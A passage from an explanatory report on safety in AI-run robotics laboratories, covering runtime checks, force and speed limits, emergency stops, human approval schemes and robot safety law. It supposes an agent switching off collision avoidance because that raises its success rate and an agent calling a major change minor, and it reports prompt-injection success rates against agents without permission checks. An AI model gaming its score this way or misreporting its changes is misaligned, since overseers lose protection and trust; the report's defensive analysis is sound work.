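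It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the external checks, because LEASH gives the model that controls the robot the same safety policy that the checks use. In simulation, the first review blocked about half of the unsafe tasks, and the controlling model refused the rest. Zhu and colleagues did not test each part separately because they considered it too expensive.

Much of the harm that remained came from poor control. GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 both struck the tabletop in physical trials, and Grok 4.7 also hit the wrist camera. Zhu and colleagues left GPT-6 Luna out of the main physical tests because it moved the arm unpredictably. Approving a sensible action doesn't ensure that the robot carries it out well, so LEASH still needs lower-level limits. Such a review would probably also be too slow to check each of the 30 targets that an ENPIRE policy sets every second, but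 it could check the scene before each trial and reset.

*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate each of a laboratory's existing written safety rules into a check on particular substances and actions. For example, a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach, becomes a check that blocks the robot from pouring one into the other.

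In simulation, the rate of unsafe events was 39.5% when an untrained model translated the rules and 23.8% with the full trained system. Unnecessary interventions also fell, from 11.3% to 6.2%. Translation is still a weak point, since the full system reproduced the exact condition only 23% of the time on rules from unfamiliar sources. A mistranslated rule may be especially risky because people believe it protects them.

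Conditions can also change after an action has passed its checks. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,000 simulated trials of a system that checks actions beforehand and monitors them as they run. The system intercepted 96.2% of unauthorized actions. When conditions changed during a run, it reduced the share of cases in which the robot continued unsafely from 100% to 22.2%. Other systems with safety checks were equally good at blocking actions beforehand, but none detected problems during execution.

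### Planning around obstacles

A collision-aware planner searches for a path that keeps the arm away from every obstacle in a geometric model of the scene. ENPIRE uses one, cuRobo, in its resets. Such a planner can't avoid an object that is missing from its model, such as a cup that someone put down after the last camera image. It also protects only the movements it plans, not those of a trained policy that sets joint targets directly.

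Tasks that require contact are difficult because a planner normally treats contact as a collision. In ENPIRE's interface for simulated kitchen tasks, the agent's program can therefore turn collision avoidance off. For example, the command `nudge_brutal` makes a small movement without it. Collision avoidance is on by default, and Xiao and colleagues reserve the exceptions for brief, deliberate contact and for known errors in the collision model. However, the agent's program determines when an exception applies.

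The same interface leaves out commands that would let the program reset the trial or read the true positions of objects, because these would make the score unfair. The score is therefore better protected from the agent than the collision check is. This is reasonable in a simulator, where nothing can break, but would be a bad priority on hardware.

An agent could misuse such an exception without bad intentions. Suppose a camera error places a motherboard 1 cm too high in the planner's model, so the planner rejects some attempts that would have succeeded. Turning off collision avoidance would raise the success rate, so an agent that keeps any change with that effect would leave it off. The arm would then have no protection from real obstacles. It would be safer to allow contact only within a few centimeters of the slot, at low speed and with limited force, and to store these bounds where the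 agent can't edit them.

### Limits on position and speed

ENPIRE's physical robots have fixed bounds on where and how their arms may move. The agent can't change these bounds during the experiment, and if an arm breaches them, the trial ends as a failure.

Whether this teaches a policy to avoid the bounds depends on how the policy learns. In reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a breach gets the same reward as a harmless miss. Suppose a cautious policy succeeds in 80% of trials and never breaks a bound, while a hasty one succeeds in 82% and breaks a bound in 10%. Training would favor the hasty policy. If each breach carried an extra penalty $c$, the average rewards would be 0.80 and $0.82 - 0.10c$, so training would favor the cautious policy once $c$ exceeded 0.2.

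Behavior cloning that copies only successful trials learns nothing from a breach, which counts as a failed trial. A coding agent can learn more if the log records breaches separately from other failures. It can then look for the cause and change the code or the training data, as the endoscopy agent did after failed attempts.

Ending the trial also doesn't prevent the breach that triggered it. A safety filter tries to prevent it by slowing the arm as it approaches the boundary. A simple filter uses the rule

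$$u \le a(x_{\max} - x),$$

where $u$ is the commanded speed toward the boundary, $x_{\max}$ is the boundary's position, $x$ is the arm's position and $a$ sets how sharply the arm must slow down. If $a$ is 2 per second and the arm has 0.1 m left, the filter caps its speed at 0.2 m/s. With 0.05 m left, the cap falls to 0.1 m/s.

An arm that always moves at the highest permitted speed covers most of the distance to the boundary quickly, then moves more and more slowly. If it starts at distance $d_0$, the distance left after time $t$ is $d_0e^{-at}$. Starting from 0.1 m, about 1.4 cm remains after one second, and in theory the arm never reaches the boundary. The arm must be able to brake quickly enough to stay within the speed limit, which here means decelerating at 0.4 m/s² when 0.1 m remains.

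This is a basic example of a control barrier function, one of several established methods that Sinha and colleagues list for keeping a robot out of a defined set of unsafe states. LabGuard includes a similar filter for workspace, joint and speed limits.

However, the filter depends on the arm's estimated position. Suppose the arm is 7 cm from the boundary but the estimate is 10 cm. The filter then allows 0.2 m/s, when the correct cap is 0.14 m/s. When the arm reaches the true boundary, the estimated distance is still 3 cm, so the filter allows 0.06 m/s and the arm can end up almost 3 cm past it.

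An engineer can subtract the largest expected error from the estimated distance before applying the rule. This works as long as the real error stays below that margin, but it reduces the space the robot can use. The boundary may also be in the wrong place even when the arm's joint sensors are accurate. For example, if someone nudges the table, the old coordinates no longer match the positions of the obstacles on it.

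### Limits on force

A force limit can still help when a position estimate is wrong. ENPIRE's gripper closes until it reaches a set force rather than a set width. If the robot misaligns a part, Xiao and colleagues intend the gripper to stall safely instead of pushing hard enough to damage something. They consider this essential because nobody is beside the fleet to intervene.

The force limit applies directly only to the fingers. It limits how hard the arm can push a pin downward only because the pin slips in the grip. If each of two fingers presses with force $N$ and the coefficient of friction is $\mu$, the pin slips at a push of about $2\mu N$. With a grip of 10 newtons per finger and a coefficient of 0.5, that is 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a 1 kg object. Slipping doesn't limit the force if the object is braced against the gripper's body or if the arm's elbow hits a camera stand.

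The arm's motors push harder the farther the arm is from its target, so the force grows if something blocks the arm and the policy keeps moving the target away. Capping the joint torque, or the distance between the target and the arm's current position, would limit this force. The controller can apply such a cap 100 times a second, whether the command came from a bad policy, a software bug or a manipulated model.

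### The emergency stop

An emergency stop has to work when the other layers have failed, so it shouldn't depend on the agent or its computer. The models that Ramos Silva and Burke tested had median response times of 0.6 to 3.1 seconds, with no upper limit on how long a response could take. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s would travel between 30 cm and 1.5 m in that median time. The researchers conclude that no function with a deadline should depend on a language model. During their physical flights, a safety pilot held a radio switch that could cut the motors without going through the model or the server. They demonstrated the switch on both drones that flew scored trials.

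The safest response depends on the robot and the task. Cutting the power makes a drone fall and may drop an arm without brakes onto the table. Holding an arm still can also be dangerous if it is pressing on someone's hand. Ramos Silva and Burke set their drones to land if they lost the radio link or the battery ran low.

A stop button also needs someone to press it, and a movement as sudden as the endoscope's lunge leaves too little time to react. In an unattended laboratory, a sensor or a watchdog has to trigger the stop, and safety standards cover how reliable this automatic stop must be.

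### Testing in simulation before release

A laboratory can require every program to pass a simulated run before it moves any hardware. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a system that does this for a robot that handles liquids. VERID keeps a virtual copy of the equipment, including the contents of each container, and runs each set of commands on this copy before the robot carries them out.

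In one experiment, the agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once, but the tips spanned 72.0 mm and the trough was only 71.2 mm long. The simulator rejected the move, and the agent switched to seven tips. The command was valid code, so a check that ignored the dimensions would probably have accepted it.

The simulator did not catch problems caused by physical effects it left out. In a dilution experiment, some pipette tips pressed against the bottoms of the wells and were partly blocked, and dense dye stayed at the bottom. Each step should have halved the concentration, but most diluted the dye by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5. A person found the cause by watching a video of the run.

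*ReSkill* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much performance a robot arm system lost outside the simulator. The researchers recorded one human demonstration of each of eight tasks and used it to rebuild the scene in simulation. A coding agent developed a program for each task in the simulator, and the researchers ran the finished programs unchanged on the real robot.

The programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 physical ones, so the failure rate rose from 10% to 22.5%. Every task had one or two fewer successes in the physical trials than in simulation. Six of the 18 physical failures began with perception errors, such as when a reflection hid an object from the image model. Eight occurred while the robot was handling objects, such as when a block slipped as one arm passed it to the other. In the remaining four, sensing errors caused the program to start the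 next step too early or too late.

These results measure task success, not damage, but a simulator that leaves out a reflection or a slip may also miss a resulting collision. *RESET* similarly argues that a success rate from an inaccurate simulation is weak evidence about the real world. Li and colleagues note that researchers rarely measure whether a robot that passes a given test in simulation also passes it on hardware.

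Simulation can catch large mistakes before they reach the robot. Even a crude simulator would probably reveal a bug that doubles the size of every movement, though it might miss a small change in how hard the arm presses on a pin. The first physical trials could then run at reduced speed and force. But some policies behave differently when slowed down, so a safe slow trial would not guarantee safety at full speed.

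## What do people still have to decide, watch and repair?

Hard limits protect a robot only if someone has chosen them well. Before an autonomous experiment, people also have to set the goal, check the methods for judging success and resetting the experiment, and decide which of the agent's changes need permission. During the run, someone may have to watch the robots and free any that get stuck. People also maintain the equipment and audit the results.

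Laboratories divide this work differently. *An AI scientist for autonomous quantum microscopy of magnetic minerals* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that operate a microscope to map the magnetic fields of mineral grains. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory where agents use microwave pulses to control quantum spins in a diamond. The table compares both with ENPIRE.

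| Work | ENPIRE | Quantum microscope | Diamond-spin laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | People choose the task | People set the scientific goals | Agents choose the research question |
| Checking the setup | People correct the judge and reset | People verify the controls and calibration | People set and check the voltage and power limits |
| Permission during the run | Agents need none for commands or code | People review the plan but not each step | A safety agent approves the experiment |
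| Physical work | People set up and operate the fleet | People prepare samples and change the apparatus | People build the apparatus |
| Judging the results | The frozen success judge | People review the interpretation | Other agents |

ENPIRE's agents can't choose their goal, but they have great freedom in how they pursue it. The diamond-spin agents choose their own question but need approval before they run the experiment. A single scale from "supervised" to "autonomous" would not show this difference.

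Checking the setup need not take long for a simple task. Zhou and colleagues estimate that preparing AutoEval for a new task takes one to three hours of human work. People also don't have to read all the code, because they can test its results against data that wasn't used to produce them. After the microscope's agents calibrated its magnetic coils, Yao and colleagues compared the calibration's predictions with measurements at 12 settings that the agents had not used to fit it. The typical error was 1.2 microtesla, about the size of the instrument's noise. Testing ENPIRE's zip-tie judge on images withheld from training is a similar check.

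### The case for and against ENPIRE's permissions

Until August 2026, users had to approve Claude Code's commands and file changes by default. Xiao and colleagues bypass such approval prompts in ENPIRE, and the agents' sandboxes allow unrestricted internet access.

The obvious advantage is speed. In the pin run described earlier, one team of agents tried 86 ideas in about three hours, or one every two minutes. If a person spent a minute approving each idea, the approvals would take up almost half of the session. Each idea requires many commands, so approving every command would take much longer and often leave the robots idle.

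The prompts may also protect less than they appear to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% rejected it. Auto mode, an automated check that reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

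Approval fatigue explains part of the testers' poor performance. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Shorter sessions would not solve the problem, because even fresh testers missed most of the dangerous commands. Adding the testers to auto mode would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to only 89.6%, because they caught just six that auto mode had allowed.

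Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects. An engineer might pay more attention when a mistake could break a robot in the same room. The study also used only software commands, so it doesn't show how well people or automated checks detect dangerous movements.

The objection to ENPIRE's arrangement is that no one reviews a change before it reaches the hardware. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls turning off all permission prompts "unsafe in most situations". It describes sandboxes as safe but a lot of work to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability. ENPIRE has a sandbox, but unrestricted internet access leaves a large gap in its protection.

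One danger is prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned a test of 72 such attacks, each tried ten times. When the agents ran without permission checks, the attacks succeeded 19% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and 0.09% of the time, on average, against recent Claude models. ENPIRE used older models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so neither figure applies directly to it. The testers also developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, one of the models in ENPIRE, so the attacks might work better against that model than against newer Claude models.

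A laboratory could make it less risky for its agents to read research papers by limiting them to a few sites or by downloading a collection of papers beforehand. A malicious paper could still contain a prompt injection, but the agent would have fewer places to send stolen data.

Auto mode would be a reasonable compromise for the agent's software commands, but it returns to manual approval after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If that happened overnight, the agent would have to wait for someone to respond, so the laboratory would need to count these stops as interventions when planning its staffing.

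### What should a person approve?

A person could approve each motion, each code change, each experiment, or only the limits the agent works within. These options differ in how often the person has to decide and which hazards the person can catch before they cause harm.

| What the person approves | How often on the pin task | What it can catch in time | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each motion | 30 times a second | A visibly wrong movement, if the robot waits | Almost everything at normal speed |
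| Each code change | About every two minutes | Deleted data, or a bug that doubles every movement | A bad policy that comes from sound code |
| Each experiment | Before each batch of trials | An unsuitable task, a cluttered table or an untested policy at full speed | Anything that changes after the start |
| Only the bounds | Once per setup | Nothing by itself, but the limits then act throughout the run | Harm within the bounds |

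Approving each motion makes sense only when the robot can wait. For example, a researcher might approve each step as an arm moves slowly toward an expensive part for the first time. ENPIRE's policies normally move the robot too fast for this.

A person who approves each code change can catch a mistake in the code but not a bad movement that a policy has learned. Approving each command doesn't catch it either, because the same command starts a trial whether the policy moves the robot gently or violently. The reviewer would need to watch a simulated run or a slow physical trial to see the difference.

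A person who approves a whole experiment can consider circumstances that limits on a robot's speed or force don't cover. Sinha and colleagues give the example of turning off a building's electricity, which is safe only during scheduled maintenance. Someone who knows the schedule can decide beforehand whether to allow it.

People may also think harder about a plan than about a single command. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of its individual permission prompts. This is suggestive but doesn't show that people are good at spotting dangerous plans, because a user can reject a plan for being slow or inelegant. Yao and colleagues chose approval of plans for the microscope. Researchers reviewed the plans and the agents' interpretations from time to time, and the agents carried out routine steps without asking.

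Even careful approval of an experiment can't replace physical limits. In the endoscopy study, people authorized every policy before it ran, including the one that made the endoscope lunge forward.

Combining two of these levels is probably the most practical arrangement for a fleet like ENPIRE's. Hard limits would always apply, and a person would approve the first physical trials of any substantially new method. Small changes, such as a different batch size, could go ahead without approval. The laboratory would have to define "substantially new" itself, since an agent trying to save time might describe a major change as minor.

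Some hazards, such as a slow leak or an overheating motor, can develop during a run no matter how it was approved beforehand. A person or a sensor has to notice them during the run.

### The Model Hardware Standard

Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard (MHS) gives agents a common way to operate equipment such as microscopes, robot arms and liquid-handling machines. It relies mainly on people approving the bounds on what agents can do. Anthropic began testing it with research laboratories and manufacturers in August 2026.

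Each device gets a driver with simple commands, such as reading or setting a temperature. The user describes the device in ordinary language, including facts that may not be in the code, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver then produces a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and the safety limits. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude to work with factory* gives the example of a manufacturer that limits the speeds and angles an agent may use with a heavy arm.

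Anthropic's announcement describes enforced safety limits but doesn't mention a person approving individual actions. An agent can also write a script that runs a series of commands without the model reasoning about each one. In one test, Claude repeatedly adjusted a laser and used a camera to see how the beam moved, until it understood the process. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command.

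This resembles ENPIRE, where the policy moves the arms without waiting for the coding agent. Neither a person nor a language model reviews each movement, so safety depends heavily on the limits in the file. The user can write the description alone or with an agent that interviews them. If the user misremembers the highest safe speed, or the agent misunderstands the answer, the driver may enforce the wrong limit. A person should check each limit against the manual, then test it with a command that slightly exceeds it, under conditions where a failure would do no damage.

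Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's understanding of space and physics still requires expert oversight. Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech had to explain to Claude that foam in the protein samples was causing errors. These were physical failures that changing the software would not have fixed. Anthropic plans to develop further safety tests with its partners and publish the findings when it releases the standard as open source.

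### How many robots can one person look after?

Xiao and colleagues don't report how many interventions ENPIRE needed. The closest comparison is AutoEval, where one station needed three interventions in 24 hours. At that rate, eight stations would need 24 a day, or one an hour. ENPIRE probably needs more, because handling small pins can go wrong in more ways than opening a drawer taped to a table.

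One call an hour is easy to manage by day but awkward at night. If interventions happen at random and independently, a single station has a 37% chance of getting through an eight-hour night without help. All eight stations would get through the same night without help only about once in 3,000 nights.

If a laboratory had no night staff and each station stopped when it needed help, a station would run for about five of the eight hours on average, and the fleet would complete about 63% of the work it could have done without stopping. Leaving the robots on overnight may therefore be better value than paying someone to stay, provided that a stopped robot is safe.

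Researchers who study human-robot interaction use a measure called *fan-out* to estimate how many robots one person can operate. It depends on the neglect time, $NT$, which is how long a robot can work well without attention, and the interaction time, $IT$, which is how long the person needs to get it working again:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1.$$

The operator can help other robots during one robot's neglect time, and the formula adds 1 to count that robot itself. AutoEval's neglect time is about 480 minutes, and Zhou and colleagues assume that each intervention takes one minute, so the formula gives 481 robots, which is unrealistic. The one minute covers only moving the objects back and pressing a button to resume. If walking to the station and finding the problem brought the total to ten minutes, the estimate would fall to 49 robots.

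The estimate is also very sensitive to the task. FIND's robot needed help every 12 minutes. With one-minute interventions, the formula gives 13 robots.

The formula's main weakness is that it assumes only one robot needs help at a time. In practice, two may fail at once, and one has to wait. In a standard queueing model with random failures and repair times, an operator looking after 13 robots like FIND's would be busy about 85% of the time. On average, about two robots would be waiting while the operator helped another.

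A power cut, a network fault or a bad code change that the agents had copied from each other could stop all eight of ENPIRE's stations at once. If people repaired them one at a time and each repair took ten minutes, the last station would wait 70 minutes before anyone started on it. The delay would be only a nuisance if the arms had stopped safely, but it could be dangerous if one was still pressing on something, which is another reason to have automatic emergency stops.

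In Google DeepMind's AutoRT, which used a much larger fleet, Ahn and colleagues had each person supervise three to five mobile robots or up to eight stationary ones. The stationary robots were easier to watch because they moved within a smaller area. The fleet peaked at more than 20 robots, which would have required at least four to seven supervisors at a time if all the robots had been mobile.

These ratios are lower than fan-out might suggest, partly because the supervisors did more than respond to failures. They watched robots working in offices among other people, occasionally reset a scene and steered some robots by remote control. When one person supervised three robots, the system assigned remote-control tasks less than a third of the time so that the person would not have to steer two robots at once.

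The number of available supervisors therefore determined what data the fleet collected. Ahn and colleagues prioritized remote-controlled trials, which provided more varied movements, and accepted that the other robots might get help less often. The scripted policy needed less supervision, but it succeeded in only 21% of its trials, compared with 82% when people steered the robots.

ENPIRE's eight fixed stations would be within AutoRT's limit of eight stationary robots per person. Xiao and colleagues don't say how many of their five fleet operators worked at the same time. ENPIRE's browser display shows the robots' positions, camera images and targets, so a person can watch the runs without standing beside the stations, though someone still has to go there when a pin falls on the floor.

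### Repairs that software can't make

The division between remote and physical help is familiar in automated chemistry. Sisson describes the A-Lab at Berkeley, where robots mix and bake powders overnight to make new materials. If a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the work stops and the system alerts a graduate student by email and Slack. The student can log in from bed, check the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem.

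This works well when the student can clear the fault by sending a command, but not when someone has to clean up a spill or refill a container. A person controlling a robot through cameras may also fail to notice that someone else has entered the room, so any remote repair that moves an arm should use the same hard limits as the experiment.

Agents can reduce how often people are called to fix a fault. Anthropic reports that the quantum-computing company QuEra used MHS to develop a controller for lasers that must stay at a very precise frequency. When a laser drifted off, the controller restored it without human help 99.3% of the time. A person would be needed for about one in 140 failures, though this kind of recovery requires only electronic adjustments.

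A Google study, *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), shows how much an undetected hardware fault can distort an experiment. In the study, a system called Co-Scientist designed recipes for growing thin crystals in a furnace. One recipe produced a layered material that resembled the intended one, although the researchers had not confirmed its atomic structure.

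Only 11.5% of the researchers' attempts to repeat the result succeeded, according to 机器之心's Chinese-language account, *惊！AI开始亲自动手做实验了* (2026). They traced most of the trouble to poor seals that let oxygen into the furnace. After they cleaned the quartz tube, replaced the seals and improved the maintenance routine, the success rate rose to 68%. They made these changes together, so fixing the leak may not account for the whole improvement.

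An agent that saw only the results could easily have blamed the recipe. At a success rate of 11.5%, five attempts in a row would all fail 54% of the time, so the agent would often abandon a recipe that worked. At 68%, all five would fail only 0.3% of the time. Similarly, when a gripper pad wears out or a camera shifts, an agent improving a robot policy may rewrite good code to compensate, even though a new pad costs only a few dollars.

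A robotics laboratory can look for such faults by regularly testing one policy that nobody changes. If that policy's success rate falls, the cause is probably in the hardware, the scene or the judge. Zhou and colleagues found AutoEval's overheated motors this way. The test takes robot time, but people could run it at the start of each day and after every repair. It would also help them decide when to replace parts that wear out gradually.

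### Can agents review each other's work?

The diamond-spin laboratory gives much of the reviewing to agents. One group of agents proposes research questions, and another agent, acting as principal investigator, accepts or rejects them. Over about 30 hours, this agent rejected 75 proposals, most often because they repeated known results, contained logical errors, were not significant enough or had no practical test. A manager agent noticed that the proposers kept repeating the same few ideas and told them to avoid those ideas.

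The clearest test of the agents' judgment was an experiment in which they tried to predict the diamond's response to new microwave sequences from a small number of calibration measurements. The principal-investigator agent had set ten accuracy criteria in advance, and the first full run met all of them. But two control measurements failed, so the agent ruled the run inconclusive.

Another agent found that the signal had drifted during the morning and jumped by 2.9% at 11:48, when someone in the laboratory switched on the lights. The agents changed the order of the measurements to make the experiment less sensitive to drift, but kept the original criteria. Mansouri and colleagues report that a new six-hour run passed every accuracy criterion and control.

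This is encouraging evidence that agents can reject a result that looks good. Without the controls, the agents would have accepted the first run based on the ten accuracy criteria. ENPIRE's agents decide which changes to adopt mainly by success rate, and none of them has the job of arguing that a high score might be wrong. A robotics laboratory could add such a reviewer and have it run simple controls, such as a trial in which the policy does nothing. If the judge still reported a success, either the judge or the reset would be faulty.

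However, an agent reviewing another agent's work can miss the same errors. The principal-investigator agent in the diamond study worked from written reports, while the raw measurements stayed on the instrument's computer, so it might have missed an error the experimenting agent made while processing the data. The two agents used models from different companies, OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which may have made them less likely to make the same mistakes.

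Outside review is still valuable. In 2023, the A-Lab's researchers reported that the lab had made dozens of new materials within days. Other scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. The researchers later corrected the paper. Sisson points out that people still have to verify and interpret results that machines produce faster than any human could.

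An outside reviewer needs to know what the agent did and where people helped. The microscope's agents automatically record every plan, hardware operation and analysis. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), a study of an agent that wrote recipes for a coating machine, also lists the decisions in its hardware experiments, who or what made each one, and the defects that appeared. A similar record for ENPIRE would show how often people stepped in during the 40 minutes eight robots took to learn the pin task, and whether any intervention changed the result.

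## Which safety rules and standards apply?

Safety rules for industrial robots mainly protect people, so in an unattended experiment they matter most when someone walks in to free a stuck pin or replace a gripper pad. International standards describe good practice but are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. EU machinery law places most duties on whoever builds the machine, while US law places them mostly on the employer.

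### What ISO 10218 requires

The main standard for robot arms is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot as its manufacturer sells it (ISO, 2025). Part 2 covers the finished installation, including the gripper, the objects it handles and the equipment around it (ISO, 2025). Under Part 2, laboratories count as industrial workplaces, so it is relevant to a station like ENPIRE's.

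Safety work starts with a risk assessment. Whoever assembles the installation, called the integrator, identifies the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe an injury would be, and reduces the risks that are too high. A laboratory that buys a robot arm and builds its own station is the integrator.

The integrator also sets up a safeguarded space, an area protected by guards or sensors. The simplest version is a fence with a switch that stops the robot when the gate opens. A restart interlock then keeps the robot still until someone deliberately resets it. Without one, the agent's next command could start a trial while a person's hands were on the table.

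The standard distinguishes an emergency stop, which a person triggers, from a protective stop, which a safeguard triggers. Part 2 also covers how much equipment each emergency stop controls. A laboratory with eight stations has to decide whether each button stops one station or all eight.

Each safety function, such as stopping the arm when the gate opens, must have a stated reliability. Engineers often express this as a performance level from a to e. Level d, which is common for industrial robots, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours (about 114 years) of continuous operation on average.

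Confirming such a low rate with 95% confidence by watching the robot would take about three million hours without a failure, or more than 340 years. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts, and they duplicate critical circuits so that one fault doesn't disable the safety function. These calculations don't work for a neural network's mistakes, which can occur even when every part is working properly. A learned policy or a vision-language model is therefore a poor choice for a safety function.

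The 2025 edition also includes requirements for protecting people who share the robot's space, which were previously in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. It avoids the term "collaborative robot" because safety depends on the whole application. For example, an arm light enough to bump into someone harmlessly can still injure them if it is holding scissors.

Part 2 covers three ways for people and robots to share a space. In hand-guided control, a person moves the arm directly. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it below limits for the human body, with separate limits for brief bumps and trapped body parts. Speed and separation monitoring stops the robot before a person can reach it.

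### How far away does a person have to be?

For speed and separation monitoring, the robot needs to know the *protective separation distance*, the smallest distance at which it can still stop before contact. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

Suppose a person walks toward the robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves toward the person at 0.5 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot takes another 0.3 seconds to stop.

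| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | The person's movement while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| $S_r$ | The robot's movement before it starts braking | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.05 m |
| $S_s$ | The robot's movement while braking | 0.5 × 0.3 ÷ 2 | 0.075 m |
| $C$ | How far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | Depends on the sensor | To be added |
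| $Z_d$ | Uncertainty in the person's position | Depends on the sensor | To be added |
| $Z_r$ | Uncertainty in the robot's position | Depends on the robot | To be added |

The first three terms add up to about 0.77 m. The braking distance assumes the arm slows steadily. If it stayed near full speed until the last moment, the total would be closer to 0.84 m, so the integrator should use a measured stopping distance.

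The three allowances can add more to the separation distance than all the other terms combined. ISO 13855, a standard on where to place safeguards, uses 0.85 m for $C$ with some sensors that are too coarse to detect an arm. With this value, if the person's position were uncertain by 0.10 m and the robot's by 0.02 m, the full distance would be about 1.74 m. Part 2 of ISO 10218 now has a binding annex on separation distance, which an integrator should use for a real installation.

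Most of the 0.77 m comes from the person's walking, and every extra 0.1 seconds of reaction time adds 0.21 m. A language model that took 3.1 seconds to respond, the slowest median in Ramos Silva and Burke's drone tests, would add 6.3 m.

The robot's speed also matters, because a faster arm takes longer to stop. If a new policy moved the arm at 1 m/s with the same braking strength, stopping would take 0.6 seconds and the first three terms would add up to 1.52 m, nearly twice as much. A distance that was safe for one policy is therefore safe for a new one only if something prevents the arm from moving faster.

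### The EU Machinery Regulation

A 2006 European Union directive applies until 20 January 2027, when *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces it. EU lawmakers amended the regulation in July 2026 but kept that date, and EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) confirmed the date in August.

A laboratory that builds a robot station for its own use counts as a manufacturer. Unless an exemption applies, it has to assess the risks, meet the regulation's safety requirements and declare that the station conforms. A station that follows a standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, but only if the EU has published a reference to that standard in its *Official Journal*.

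The strictest of the regulation's rules on "self-evolving behaviour" apply when a safety function relies on machine learning with such behaviour, and they require an outside body to take part in the assessment. These rules could cover a learned person detector that stops the arm, but normally not a learned policy that inserts pins, because its purpose is not to protect anyone. It is less clear how they apply to a network that stops learning before installation.

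Other requirements apply to any machine with self-evolving behavior. The control system must keep the machine within a "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The risk assessment must also include hazards that can be foreseen from how the manufacturer intends the machine's behavior to evolve.

The most relevant requirement for a coding agent concerns the limits of the safety functions, which the manufacturer sets in the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. It therefore matters little here whether the coding agent legally counts as part of the machine or as a tool of its operator.

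Some later changes count as a *substantial modification*, which makes whoever carries them out legally responsible as a manufacturer. A change to the software can qualify, but only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The original manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The machine now needs guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

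Most of an agent's edits would not meet these conditions. A different batch size creates no new hazard, and a manufacturer can plan for new policies that stay within fixed limits. An agent's change could qualify if it made the arm swing heavy parts toward a walkway and the laboratory had to connect a new laser scanner to the safety controller. The laboratory would then take on the manufacturer's duties, because an AI agent is not a legal person.

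The definition of a substantial modification can also leave out a real hazard. A new policy that sometimes flicked pins off the table could injure someone's eye. But a plastic screen might solve the problem without any change to the safety control system, so adopting the policy would probably not count as a substantial modification.

### What remains of the EU AI Act

The AI Act now affects robots mainly through the Machinery Regulation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, exempts machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

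The same amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component, under which software that only improves performance does not fulfill a safety function. But the definition still includes components whose failure endangers people, so a policy could arguably qualify if nothing else prevented the arm from hitting someone. This gives manufacturers another reason to install separate limits.

### US workplace law

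The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, has no standard specifically for robots. Employers still have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards that could cause death or serious physical harm, and they must follow general rules on guarding machines.

Another OSHA rule covers servicing. Before a worker reaches into a machine that could start unexpectedly, the employer generally has to ensure that someone disconnects the power and locks it off. Minor, routine work during production is exempt if other measures protect the worker effectively. Telling the coding agent to pause would satisfy neither the rule nor the exception, because the motors would still have power and another program could move the arm.

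OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety* is a technical guide for its inspectors, not an additional law. It lists "unexpected program changes" among the causes of contact injuries and warns that even robots that can lift only 3 kg can be part of very dangerous applications. Many research arms have about that capacity, so the warning is relevant to laboratories too.

OSHA based the guide partly on voluntary industry standards. The US version of ISO 10218 is ANSI R15.06. The trade magazine Control Design reported in *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* that work to adopt the 2025 edition was under way in the US and Canada.

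### How the rules treat research laboratories

Research laboratories are exempt from some of these rules, but seldom from all of them.

| Rule | Treatment of research laboratories |
|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Includes laboratories, but assumes that only working adults have access |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Exempts machines specially designed and built for research and for temporary use in a laboratory |
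| EU AI Act | Exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development |
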